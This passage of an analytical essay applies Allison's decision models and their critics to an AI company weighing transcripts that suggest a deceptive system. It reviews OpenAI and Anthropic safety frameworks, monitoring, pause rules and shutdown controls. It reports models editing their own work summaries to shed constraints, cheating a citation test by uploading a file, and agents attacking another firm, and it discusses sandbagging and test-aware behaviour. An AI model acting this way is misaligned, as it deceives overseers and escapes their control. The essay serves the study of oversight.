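Allison's account of the blockade has held up less well. He argued that Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba, to give Soviet leaders more time, and that the Navy left the line where it was. Dan Caldwell, in a 1978 research note based on naval records, and Joseph Bouchard, in *Command in Crisis* (1991), both disputed this, and their evidence suggests that the Navy followed its orders. The scene with the *Manual of Navy Regulations* came from a journalist's history of the crisis, and even in Allison's telling, the admiral resented questions but did not disobey orders.

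The hunt for Soviet submarines is better evidence for Model II. McNamara approved a procedure in which American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface, and Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals. The submarine crews apparently never received it. A Soviet crew armed with a nuclear torpedo could therefore mistake the signals for an attack even if the American sailors followed the procedure correctly.

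### Company safety frameworks as routines

AI companies have written down what they will do about dangerous models, so an analyst can study their routines before a crisis. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff measure what a model can do in three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as a relevant risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

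The framework has two risk levels, High and Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) lists four responses that a High rating in cybersecurity should trigger: tighter security, safeguards against misuse after release, protection against a model that behaves deceptively during heavy internal use, and help for outside defenders. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

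In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, the company said it would revise the framework, and it has meanwhile built other procedures around it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that the company should require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it.

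A routine also needs people to perform it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that it still existed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another procedure, which is much closer to an emergency drill. Automated monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company with the transcripts kept its system running while people disagreed,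 but under OpenAI's rule such a disagreement should lead to a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns automated research, and a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. The fourth concerns misalignment directly and covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue a goal on their own and conceal it.

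Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on dangers that other companies' systems create anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

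Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic dropped when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The pledge was already somewhat flexible. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic could not put a required safeguard in place at once, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

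Anthropic's current policy requires delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, its model has crossed the threshold and it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make that argument. It must then delay until it matches them. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

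The rewrite moved Anthropic's decision some way from Model II towards Model I. Under the old pledge, an analyst could forecast the outcome largely from test results and the state of the safeguards. The analyst now also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic believes it is and how two officials weigh the benefits of continuing.

### Where the transcripts would fall

The transcripts concern what the system is inclined to do, but OpenAI's thresholds measure capability. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but objected that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against it. On that reading, a deceptive system with mediocre hacking skills would not trigger them. A system that behaves differently when tested might also hide its skills and be rated too low. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists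 it as a research topic, outside the three Tracked Categories.

The 30-minute rule might not apply either, because the system in the transcripts hasn't stolen or broken into anything, and its good behaviour during tests may or may not count as an attempt to defeat safeguards.

Anthropic's policy covers this evidence better, since a system that writes much of the company's code could well meet the misalignment threshold. But the main consequence would be a written analysis, which Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that the system poses a much greater misalignment risk than any it has publicly analysed. The policy requires no delay, because such a system cannot yet replace the whole research staff.

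Some signs of misalignment are too small to meet any threshold. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its own work, in one case to disregard its normal constraints. Such edits show no dangerous capability and involve no intrusion. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures of misalignment had been ad hoc, and that it had often waited until it could collect several cases or add them to a new model's documentation.

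Since September any employee has been able to flag such behaviour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation. This gives the transcripts an action channel, although the outcome depends on how those leaders interpret them.

### What the model predicts

The three predictions below, like the stopping calculation, are a reconstruction.

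The company will respond with measures it has already built. It will extend its monitoring, tighten a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software), rerun a test or write a report. It can fall back on an older system only if engineers have kept one in working order. OpenAI's changes after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly fit this prediction. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and network barriers, extended its monitoring to more training runs, and applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. But some of the monitoring systems were new, and OpenAI paused some training, so existing tools did not determine the whole response.

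Departments will also tend to classify evidence of misalignment as a security fault or a product fault, because they already have staff and procedures for those. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model could not find the information, so it uploaded a file to a file-hosting service and tried to cite that. A security team could treat this as a data leak and block uploads, while a product team could treat it as a citation error and improve the search tool. Only a team that asked why the model had tried to cheat would learn anything about its honesty. OpenAI did not report the case as misalignment until September 2026. A forecaster should therefore consider which team sees the evidence first.

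What staff do will differ from what their leaders ordered. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and every use of a model with access to tools. Fortune reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards that its own High rating called for.

Anthropic found smaller gaps when it reviewed the first year of its policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months, partly because rushing made the tests worse. The extension may well have been sensible, and a Model II analyst would also expect it, since the organisation adjusted the rule to what its staff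 could do.

An order to shut down a system can leave a similar gap. The system may be running in hundreds of automated jobs, including some that nobody remembers starting, and the engineers may use the system itself to find them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November announcement, describes a "Control Room" that can halt further model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works through the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each job to shut itself down. The company with the transcripts may have no such control, in which case Monday's decision to stop could take effect on Wednesday.

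### Bendor and Hammond's objections

Allison inferred that organisations behave simply and predictably because they follow simple rules. Bendor and Hammond show that this inference is invalid. One of their example rules computes each decision by multiplying the previous value by one minus itself, and then by 3.7. Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The sequence never settles down, and an observer would probably think it random, although chance plays no part in it.

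A simple learning rule can also produce more complicated behaviour than the best strategy would. Suppose a safety team has two tests for deception, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. Each success makes the team slightly more likely to use the same test again, and each failure makes it slightly less likely. A perfectly rational team would end up always using the better test. Under Bendor and Hammond's formula, this team uses the better test two thirds of the time in the long run and never settles on either.

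A fixed rule can also produce varied behaviour because its inputs vary. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is simple, but how often it stops a training run depends on how many alarms go off and how quickly tired engineers can explain them. An analyst who knows the rule therefore still can't predict whether a particular run will be going on a given day.

Organisations with many rules are also hard to predict, because several rules may apply to the same case and their conditions are often vague. Bendor and Hammond compare this with a court, where a judge follows precedent but an observer may not know which precedent the judge will choose. They conclude that an analyst has to predict which rule an organisation will use, because it is easy to find one that fits afterwards. The uploaded file fits at least three procedures, so a Model II account written after the event would look convincing whichever procedure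 the company had followed.

Bendor and Hammond also object to Allison's low opinion of organisations. In his Cuban chapters the permanent bureaucracies get almost everything wrong, and the president and his advisers rescue the situation. Simon had thought that routines help people with limited minds to act more rationally than they could alone. Bendor and Hammond think the two differ because Allison compared organisations with the perfectly rational actor of Model I, while Simon compared them with a single ordinary person. They ask how the United States could have found the missiles or run a blockade if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot.

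An organisation can also be more reliable than its parts. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of the Polaris missile. If each of n teams succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If a company has three teams, each with a 50% chance of recognising a deceptive AI system, the chance that at least one recognises it is 87.5%. But the formula assumes that the teams fail independently. A system that can fool one team may fool all three in the same way, especially if they use the same tests or rely on the system to analyse the results.

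The second edition of *Essence of Decision*, published seven years after this critique, gives more weight to what organisations make possible, which partly answers the complaint that Allison had a low opinion of them. Bendor and Hammond also point out that chess has very few rules and a practically infinite number of games. A defender of Model II could reply with a weaker claim about predictability, that an analyst who knows the rules can exclude a great many moves, such as a knight moving like a rook, even if he can't predict the next one.

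An analyst who has read the company's procedures can say that a shutdown within the hour is unlikely if nobody has built the means to carry it out, but much less about which of the available measures the company will take. If the transcripts fit two procedures or none, the people in the meeting have to choose what to do, and they may want different things.

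## How does internal bargaining produce a decision?

Model III treats a decision as the result of bargaining among the people in the meeting. Allison summarized this as "the name of the game is politics". To apply the model to an AI company, an analyst first has to work out what its executives want from their posts and what power they have over one another.

### Players, posts and power

Each player has a post, and the post comes with duties, information and people to keep happy. Clayton notes in *Allison’s Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* that Allison and Halperin thought senior officials' main interest was the health of their organisation, meaning its influence, its mission and the means to carry it out. Allison thought that people who spend a career in an organisation come to believe that the country depends on it, so this interest need not be cynical.

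Players see different stakes in the same event because they hold different posts. The head of safety asks whether the transcripts show that the system is deceptive. The head of product asks whether Thursday's launch can go ahead, and the finance director worries about the next funding round. Each takes a stand on his own question, but together they have to come out of the meeting with one decision that covers all three.

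In Allison's account, a player's power depends on his advantages (such as formal authority, expertise or outside allies), his skill and will in using them, and what the other players think of both. A head of safety may understand the evidence better than anyone, but her expertise gives her little power if she dislikes confrontation or if her colleagues remember her last false alarm. The table below applies these ideas to an AI company and is a reconstruction, like the rest of that company's story.

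| Player | What the post makes pressing | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company's survival and its lead | Appoints and dismisses the other managers |
| Board | Legal duties and, in some companies, a public mission | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Head of safety | Whether the system is deceptive | Understands the evidence best |
| Head of security | Break-ins and leaks | Controls what the system can reach |
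| Head of product | Customers and release dates | Knows what a shutdown would cost |
| Investors | The value of their shares | Pay for the next round of computing power |
| Staff | Their work, shares and reputation | Can resign or talk to the press |

Allison observed that busy officials seldom work through a problem at leisure, because a deadline or event forces them to take a stand. Thursday's launch, for example, may force a decision before the researchers have finished their next test. The action channel determines who takes part. The finance director has a say if reports of odd behaviour go to the executive committee, but never hears of them if they go to a weekly research meeting, where the head of research has the last word.

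Suppose the transcripts reach the executive committee on Wednesday. The head of safety asks for a shutdown, and the head of product wants no change before the launch. The head of security has no strong view of the transcripts but has long wanted more staff for monitoring. The chief executive wants an agreed position to give the board at noon. By half past eleven, the head of product has accepted closer monitoring, the head of security has his extra staff, and the head of safety has a promise that the committee will revisit the matter on Monday. This package is what Allison calls a resultant, and nobody had proposed it when the meeting began. An outsider who saw only the closer monitoring could easily mistake it for a considered judgement about risk.

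### Ten people and three options

Suppose a committee of ten, like the one in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, must choose between stopping the system (S), restricting it (R) and continuing as before (C). The members rank the options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | S | R | C |
| Four | C | R | S |
| Two | R | C | S |

If the members compare two options at a time, R beats S by 6 to 4, because everyone except the first four prefers a restriction to a full stop. R also beats C by 6 to 4, with the votes of those who wanted to stop. R therefore beats each alternative, although only two members rank it first.

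Now suppose that nobody proposes R, and the chair asks only whether to stop the system or carry on. C wins by 6 to 4, because the two members who wanted a restriction would rather continue than stop. The company now continues without restrictions, even though no member has changed their mind.

A member who wants C can therefore get it without persuading anyone that the system is safe. He only has to keep R from being considered, for example by reporting, perhaps truthfully, that engineers could not restrict the system's access before next month. The head of safety cannot get a full stop from a vote between any two options, because S loses to both C and R. Her best option is to propose a restriction that engineers could put in place that afternoon. If she insists on a vote between stopping and doing nothing, she gets her least preferred result.

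The voting rule can have the same effect as the menu. If each member names one favourite and the top two go to a second round, S and C get four votes each, R drops out with two, and C wins the second round. If changing course requires seven votes, the system stays on or off as it was, because no option can get seven votes against another. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is therefore a larger change than it looks, because it makes a pause the default unless staff can explain the alarm.

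The order of the votes makes no difference in the original example, because all ten members treat R as a middle course between S and C. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone ranks the options along one line, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival. Suppose instead that the four who favour continuing think a restricted system would be slow and still worrying, so if they can't have C they would rather stop and fix the problem. They now rank C, S, R. S then beats R by 8 to 2, R beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats S by 6 to 4, so every option loses to some other. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, and members vote for the option they prefer each time, the third option always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can obtain any of the three outcomes.

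### Conflicting goals or conflicting beliefs

The rankings in this vote can arise even among people who want exactly the same thing. Suppose that in the earlier stopping calculation, with q at 0.2, the ten members agree on every number except p, the probability that the system is misaligned. Four members put p at 0.5, which makes a full stop worth 13 and a restriction 11, so they rank S, R, C. Four put p at 0.05, which makes a restriction worth −2.5 and a stop −9.5, so they rank C, R, S. The remaining two put p at 0.2, which makes a restriction worth 2 and a stop −2, so they rank R, C, S.

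Bendor and Hammond thought that Allison had not separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about facts clearly enough. They cite a 1959 essay by James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, who expected people to bargain when they disagree about goals, but to argue over the evidence when they share goals and disagree about facts. People who share a goal have little reason to trade concessions if they can show one another what is true. Their arguments may still be bitter when the stakes are high, so a bitter argument doesn't prove that their goals conflict.

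An analyst can tell the two apart by watching how members respond to new evidence. If a test that everyone trusts raised p to 0.5 for all ten members, all ten would vote to stop. Suppose instead that the four who favour continuing accept the new figure but value the company's lead at 150 rather than 50. They would then choose the restriction, and would prefer it to a full stop even if they were certain that the system was misaligned. More transcripts could not change their votes, so the head of safety would have to offer them something in exchange for their support.

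### Must the person in charge bargain?

The ten-person example gives everyone one vote, unlike a company with a chief executive or the American government. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, called the bureaucratic view of foreign policy "misleading, dangerous, and compelling". He argued that it was misleading because it hid the president's power. The president chooses the heads of departments, usually picks people who share his values, and can dismiss them. He also decides who can advise him directly, which Krasner considered the most important action channel. Kennedy included his brother, the attorney general, in the missile crisis discussions although that office gave him no claim to be there. Departments also depend on the president for budgets and prestige. The president therefore partly shapes the other players' preferences.

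In the committee of ten, C would have beaten R by 6 to 4 if the chief executive had replaced two of the four cautious members with people who wanted to continue. An analyst who studied only the meeting would describe a fair vote and miss that the appointments had decided the result.

Krasner also called the bureaucratic politics model dangerous because it relieves leaders of responsibility. Voters can hold a president responsible for a bad policy only if he could have chosen a better one. If the Vietnam War was the product of a bureaucratic machine, then nobody is to blame for it and replacing the president is pointless. Krasner thought leaders would find this explanation convenient, since they might prefer to seem ineffectual rather than wicked. A chief executive who said that "the process" had settled on closer monitoring would be using the same excuse, but she could still be responsible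 for how that process was designed.

Krasner also re-examined Allison's Cuban evidence. He argued that another president might have accepted the political damage of relying on diplomacy, and Kennedy had published a book under his name, *Profiles in Courage*, about politicians who accepted such damage. He also argued that the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force could account for at most five of the ten days by which the U-2 flight was delayed. Pilots had attempted a flight on 9 October, but the engine failed, and bad weather then held them up. Officials had restricted flights over western Cuba in September because new anti-aircraft missiles made losing a plane more likely, and weighing that risk is an ordinary Model I calculation.

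Krasner doubted that a more confident Air Force would have changed the decision about the surgical air strike. The president had learned at the Bay of Pigs to distrust military estimates, and a surprise attack reminded his brother of Pearl Harbor. A blockade also left the air strike available for later.

Bendor and Hammond argue more generally that a superior will avoid bargaining with subordinates if he can, because by bargaining he concedes that they may have goals of their own, and losing weakens him. They found that he can't easily avoid it if the subordinates have outside allies who can hurt him, such as a congressional committee, or if they know things that he doesn't.

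Even then the president may not have to bargain. Art pointed out in a 1973 critique that if senior officials disagree among themselves, the president can side with whichever group he likes. A president can also remedy his own ignorance by paying attention. Wilfrid Kohl tested several models against American policy towards Europe under Nixon, and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his closest aides paid little attention or had no clear view. Subordinates who exploit a superior's ignorance would be foolish to bargain openly, because the offer would alert him. They do better to influence what he hears about, which options he sees and how his order is carried out.

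Subordinates can make even an outright order difficult to impose. Payne (2023) argues that although an American president may command the military to carry out almost any lawful policy, officers can make the order more politically damaging by appealing to the public or stalling. An AI company's staff can apply similar pressure. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman.

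A chief executive is in some ways weaker than Krasner's president. She has no fixed term, her board can remove her at short notice, and her best researchers can take their knowledge to a rival within weeks. AI companies therefore often meet the condition of outside support. One exception is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so his subordinates have few allies who could overrule him.

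Krasner conceded that Allison was convincing on how orders are carried out, because even a president who spent nearly all his time on the blockade had trouble controlling it. He also conceded that a president short of time may have to accept the options that departments have ready, though he could improve them if he had longer. Someone who can overrule all ten members of the committee is therefore still limited to the restrictions that have been prepared.

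### Where the safety team sits

Allison wrote about politics in a hierarchy, but Bendor and Hammond complained that he said almost nothing about how the hierarchy affects the politics. They recommended Warner Schilling's older study of the 1950 defence budget. Reformers at the time wanted to replace the Army, Navy and Air Force with commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. Schilling expected the old quarrels to continue in new places. The Air Force and the Navy would still dispute whether to launch a nuclear strike from land or sea, but inside the command for all-out war. An argument between Air Force officers over tactical and strategic planes would become a dispute between two commands. The reorganization would therefore change which questions the people at the top settled and which they left to their subordinates.

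Hammond later likened an organisation's structure to a legislature's agenda, because both determine which options people compare first. Suppose the head of safety reports to the head of research. The two compare S with R, agree on a restriction, and send only that to the chief executive, who weighs it against C. She never considers a full stop, and may not know that anyone suggested it. If the head of safety reports directly to her instead, she receives all three options.

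Research on government agencies with a strong sense of mission suggests that a direct line is not a complete solution. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, finds that insulating such a "missionary" agency from others helps it keep its purpose but gives it less chance to spread its ideas through the rest of government. By analogy, a safety team with its own budget and offices could hold firm views about the transcripts but have little effect on the engineers who run the system. A team spread among the product groups would have more daily influence but might gradually adopt those groups' views.

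Leaders may also have reasons to choose a structure that informs them badly. *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost 2024) argues that the institutions that give leaders the best information also give the bureaucracy the power to punish them, so some leaders forgo those institutions. A chief executive who excludes the head of safety from the meeting hears less about the transcripts, but nobody who attended can later say they warned her.

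### Do posts predict positions?

The best-known claim in Model III is that "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied it most confidently to budgets and procurement, using the dispute over the B-36 bomber as his example. As expected from their offices, Admiral Arthur Radford told Congress that the plane was a bad gamble, while the Secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, praised what it could do with an atomic bomb. Wood (2026) still uses a strong version of the claim, predicting that each member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff will try to enlarge his own budget and prestige.

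The claim that officials' posts determine their positions fits the missile crisis poorly. Krasner observed that the generals called for force, but McNamara, who headed the same department, was among the more cautious. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who wanted an air strike, had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president. In 1966 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy in Vietnam while the Secretary of State took the military's side. Allison had allowed for this by saying that players bring "baggage" to their posts, such as values and old commitments. Krasner answered that if this baggage explains their positions, their posts don't.

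Art went further, arguing that senior officials often share a picture of the world and so have little to bargain over. When the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic, the principal officials all agreed that force was needed once they saw that nothing less would work. But Art expected bureaucrats to get their way on "bread and butter issues", such as procurement, when neither the president nor Congress took much interest.

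*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994) tested whether officials' posts and loyalties shape decisions, using the US Navy's mix of ships and aircraft. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, surface sailors and submariners, which they call "unions". Each union wants money for its own aircraft, ships or submarines. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, comes from one of these unions and has great influence over what the Navy buys. One civilian Secretary of the Navy compared his own job to driving a huge truck whose steering wheel wasn't connected to anything. If posts and loyalties matter anywhere, they should matter here, and the Navy should favor aircraft more when an aviator is in charge.

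Rhodes examined three outcomes:

- the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft, in the budgets for 1956 to 1988
- the share of new shipbuilding tonnage that went to each type of vessel, from 1953 to 1988
- yearly changes in the make-up of the fleet, from 1950 to 1986

He used a regression to compare budgets in years when an aviator, a submariner or a surface sailor was in charge, separating the effect of the chief's background from those of wars and long-term trends. The chief's background had no statistically significant effect on the aircraft budget. The only clear pattern was a slow decline in the aircraft share, whoever was in charge. Submariners did not build more submarines and, if anything, built slightly fewer.

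The most striking case is Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who thought he had won a bureaucratic battle that had no visible effect on the budgets. Zumwalt, a surface sailor who became chief of naval operations in 1970, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected an excessive emphasis on aviation under his three predecessors. But aircraft received an average of 34.5% of procurement money in his years and 35.5% in theirs, a difference well within the ordinary variation. Aircraft even received a larger share under Zumwalt than under his immediate predecessor, who had given them 31.6%.

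Rhodes concluded that ideas explained the Navy's choices better than interests did. Officers of every community had learned from the strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan to picture naval war as a concentrated battle fleet defeating the enemy's. If the same is true of AI companies, whether an executive runs product or safety may matter less than whether the executives as a group think of a model as a tool with faults or as something that could have its own aims.

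A modest effect might not have shown up in Rhodes's statistics, because only about ten chiefs held the post during those budgets, and none between 1947 and 1982 was a submariner. Civilian leaders also sometimes preferred moderates for the job, which would hide the effect of an officer's background and support Krasner's point about appointments. And if the three communities had struck a stable bargain, their shares would stay much the same whoever was chief. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the most powerful player's loyalties predict the outcome, but weaker evidence against bargaining itself.

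The best evidence on crises comes from Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022). It covers 61 Cold War episodes, from Eisenhower to Carter, in which the American president considered using force, and collects 5,404 statements that 176 advisers made to the president. Schub found that civilian officials in the State Department were as likely as those in the Defense Department to favour the more aggressive course.

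Schub argues that what advisers know depends on their post, and posts did predict what advisers talked about. State Department officials said more about the other side's politics, such as its unity and resolve, while other advisers concentrated on its weapons and forces. State Department officials also expressed more uncertainty, largely because politics is harder to observe than missile sites.

For an AI crisis, the bureaucratic politics model may be more useful when it focuses on how confident the players are rather than on their conflicting goals. The finance director can state the cost of a two-week shutdown to the nearest million, but the head of safety can say only that the transcripts probably indicate deception. Both are honestly reporting what their posts allow them to see. If Allison was right that confident players beat doubtful ones, the head of safety starts at a disadvantage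 even when everyone shares her goals.

### What the Kennedy tapes recorded

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the ExCom's meetings, and Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997). Historians can use the recordings to check Model III against what people said at the time, though Kennedy, unlike nearly all of his advisers, knew he was being recorded.

The White House recordings of the Cuban missile crisis contain further evidence against predicting officials' positions from their posts. Robert Kennedy's memoir presents him as a steady opponent of a surprise attack, but on the first day he wondered aloud whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext for invasion. According to a summary the president dictated late on 18 October, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had wanted to leave the missiles alone in that evening's discussion.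 By the next morning Bundy was arguing for an air strike, although he held the same post and had much the same information. The Joint Chiefs fit the proverb "where you stand depends on where you sit" much better. When they met the president on 19 October they all wanted to bomb, and LeMay told him that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich.

The recordings also contain little bargaining in the ordinary sense. Bendor and Hammond, working from Allison's account, had already noticed that ExCom members did not trade favours, split differences or leak to the press, and that the blockade was the option Kennedy and his closest advisers favoured. The blockade is therefore an odd example of a resultant. On the tapes, people mostly try to persuade one another, and often succeed. In his dictated summary, Kennedy remarked that opinion had moved during the day from an air strike to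 a blockade, and his own had moved too. His advisers changed the decision by persuading him, and neither Krasner's argument nor a count of votes accounts for that kind of influence.

The clearest conflict came on 27 October. Khrushchev had publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy said repeatedly that most of the world would think this a fair trade. Most of the advisers who spoke opposed it because they feared allies would feel betrayed. The same afternoon, they learned that a missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba. The ExCom had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the launch site if this happened, but Kennedy held back. He got his way on both questions, although most of the committee opposed him.

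President Kennedy settled his brother's secret offer to Dobrynin on the Turkish missiles with a handful of advisers in the Oval Office, and they agreed not to tell the rest of the ExCom. This supports Krasner, since the president moved the decision to a smaller group. But a president who could ignore his advisers would not have needed to keep the secret from them. Other people could still cause trouble for him by revealing the trade, so they influenced the form of the deal even though they had no say in its substance.

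In *Talk at the Brink* (2012), the sociologist David Gibson studied the recordings using conversation analysis, which examines in detail how people take turns, interrupt, and pick up or drop a subject. He found that the group kept retelling the same stories about the future, and sometimes settled on an option only after its most frightening consequences had dropped out of the story. Early in the week, advisers saw that a blockade would give Soviet crews time to finish the missiles, so if it failed, the United States would have to attack missiles that were ready to fire. That danger remained when the group came to favour a blockade, but members had largely stopped mentioning it, or others cut them off when they did.

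If Gibson is right, the players form their rankings partly in the meeting, unlike the members in the ten-person example, who arrive with fixed ones. The result can then depend on who was interrupted. Support for a partial measure is especially likely to depend on how the discussion goes. The company's executives may find closer monitoring acceptable because nobody keeps asking what they will do if the monitors catch the system deceiving them a month later, when it has written another month's worth of their code.

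### Too many variables

Bendor and Hammond called Model III "an analytical kitchen sink". Allison's version includes posts, personalities, past commitments, debts, skill, reputations, deadlines and misunderstandings, and he also remarked that men's metabolisms differ. With so many variables, an analyst can explain any outcome afterwards but can't tell which variables caused it. Some of Allison's propositions also aren't clearly connected to bargaining. For instance, he predicted that in a nuclear crisis an ad hoc group around the president would make the main decisions. That may well be true, but it could be just as true if nobody bargained.

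Allison partly conceded this, comparing the task with predicting the result of a poker game, which requires a great deal of information about the cards and the players. In a 1992 review of two decades of work on Models II and III, David Welch raised the same difficulty. He found only weak evidence that officials' preferences and influence follow from their posts. Such links would make the model practical to use, because posts are fairly easy to observe. Without them, the analyst needs to know about each player as an individual, and historians gain that knowledge only after the decision, too late to forecast it.

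### The defenders' replies

Allison and Zelikow answered some of the criticism in the second edition of *Essence of Decision*. They explained that where a player stands "depends" on where he sits because his post substantially affects his position, and that they had never meant that the post determines the position. This reading of the proverb is reasonable and fits McNamara's caution, but it gives up most of the proverb's predictive value, because any position a player takes is consistent with his post mattering somewhat.

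Allison had a reply to Krasner in the first edition. He wrote that if the president simply wins, an analyst using Model III tries to specify the details of the game that made the victory possible. Bendor and Hammond thought this was much weaker than the model's main claim that presidents have to bargain to make policy. They were right that the two claims differ. If the model covers both a president who bargains and one who gives orders, neither can count as evidence against it.

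Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon under McNamara, defended the idea better by describing a case. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs wanted a large system to shoot down Soviet missiles, and powerful senators supported them. McNamara thought it would be useless and would speed up the arms race. President Johnson did not want to break with either side a year before an election. In September McNamara gave a speech arguing at length that the United States should not build a defence against Soviet missiles, and then announced a small one against Chinese missiles. He had opposed any deployment, and the chiefs had wanted a far larger one.

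Johnson's choice is a much better example of a resultant than the blockade. He had all the formal authority that Krasner describes and was paying attention, but he still compromised because his subordinates had allies who could hurt him. The decision also concerned a weapons programme, so each side had months to gather support. In the missile crisis, secrecy kept most such allies out during the week that mattered.

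More recent defenders of the bureaucratic politics model make different claims for it. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, treat an adviser's organisation as one influence on the adviser's views, alongside ideology and social surroundings, and stress that leaders design the process through which they hear from advisers. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, describe a revival of research that challenges several older beliefs about how much influence bureaucracies have. Most of this work depends on the observation that leaders rely on other people for information and options, which none of Allison's critics denied, rather than on the claim that diplomats want talks and generals want war.

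Bendor and Hammond suggested a smaller model based on authority, expertise and outside political support. For the company with the transcripts, an analyst would find out who can dismiss whom, who understands the evidence, and which players have support on the board, among the investors or in government. If the chief executive's job is secure and she follows the evidence closely, her goals and beliefs will predict the decision better than a study of her managers, as long as someone has prepared the option she wants. If two directors are looking for a reason to remove her and the head of product can contact them, the closer monitoring on Friday is probably the result of bargaining.

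## What did later theories of crisis decision-making add?

In the bargaining model, people arrive at a meeting with positions and push for them. The model doesn't explain how they came to hold those positions, why some of them keep quiet, or why certain options never come up. Psychologists and political scientists have worked on these gaps since the 1970s. They were not writing about AI, so the predictions below for an AI crisis are reconstructed from their work.

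### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1971 that a close group under stress may value agreement more than accuracy, a pattern he called groupthink. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and the others take their silence for agreement. Anyone who objects comes under pressure to stop, and some members act as "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome information. According to The Psychologist, Janis thought that the stress of vital, emotional issues makes people search less carefully, distort warnings and rationalise.

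Allison expected officials in doubt to pick a side and fight for it, whereas Janis's official says nothing.

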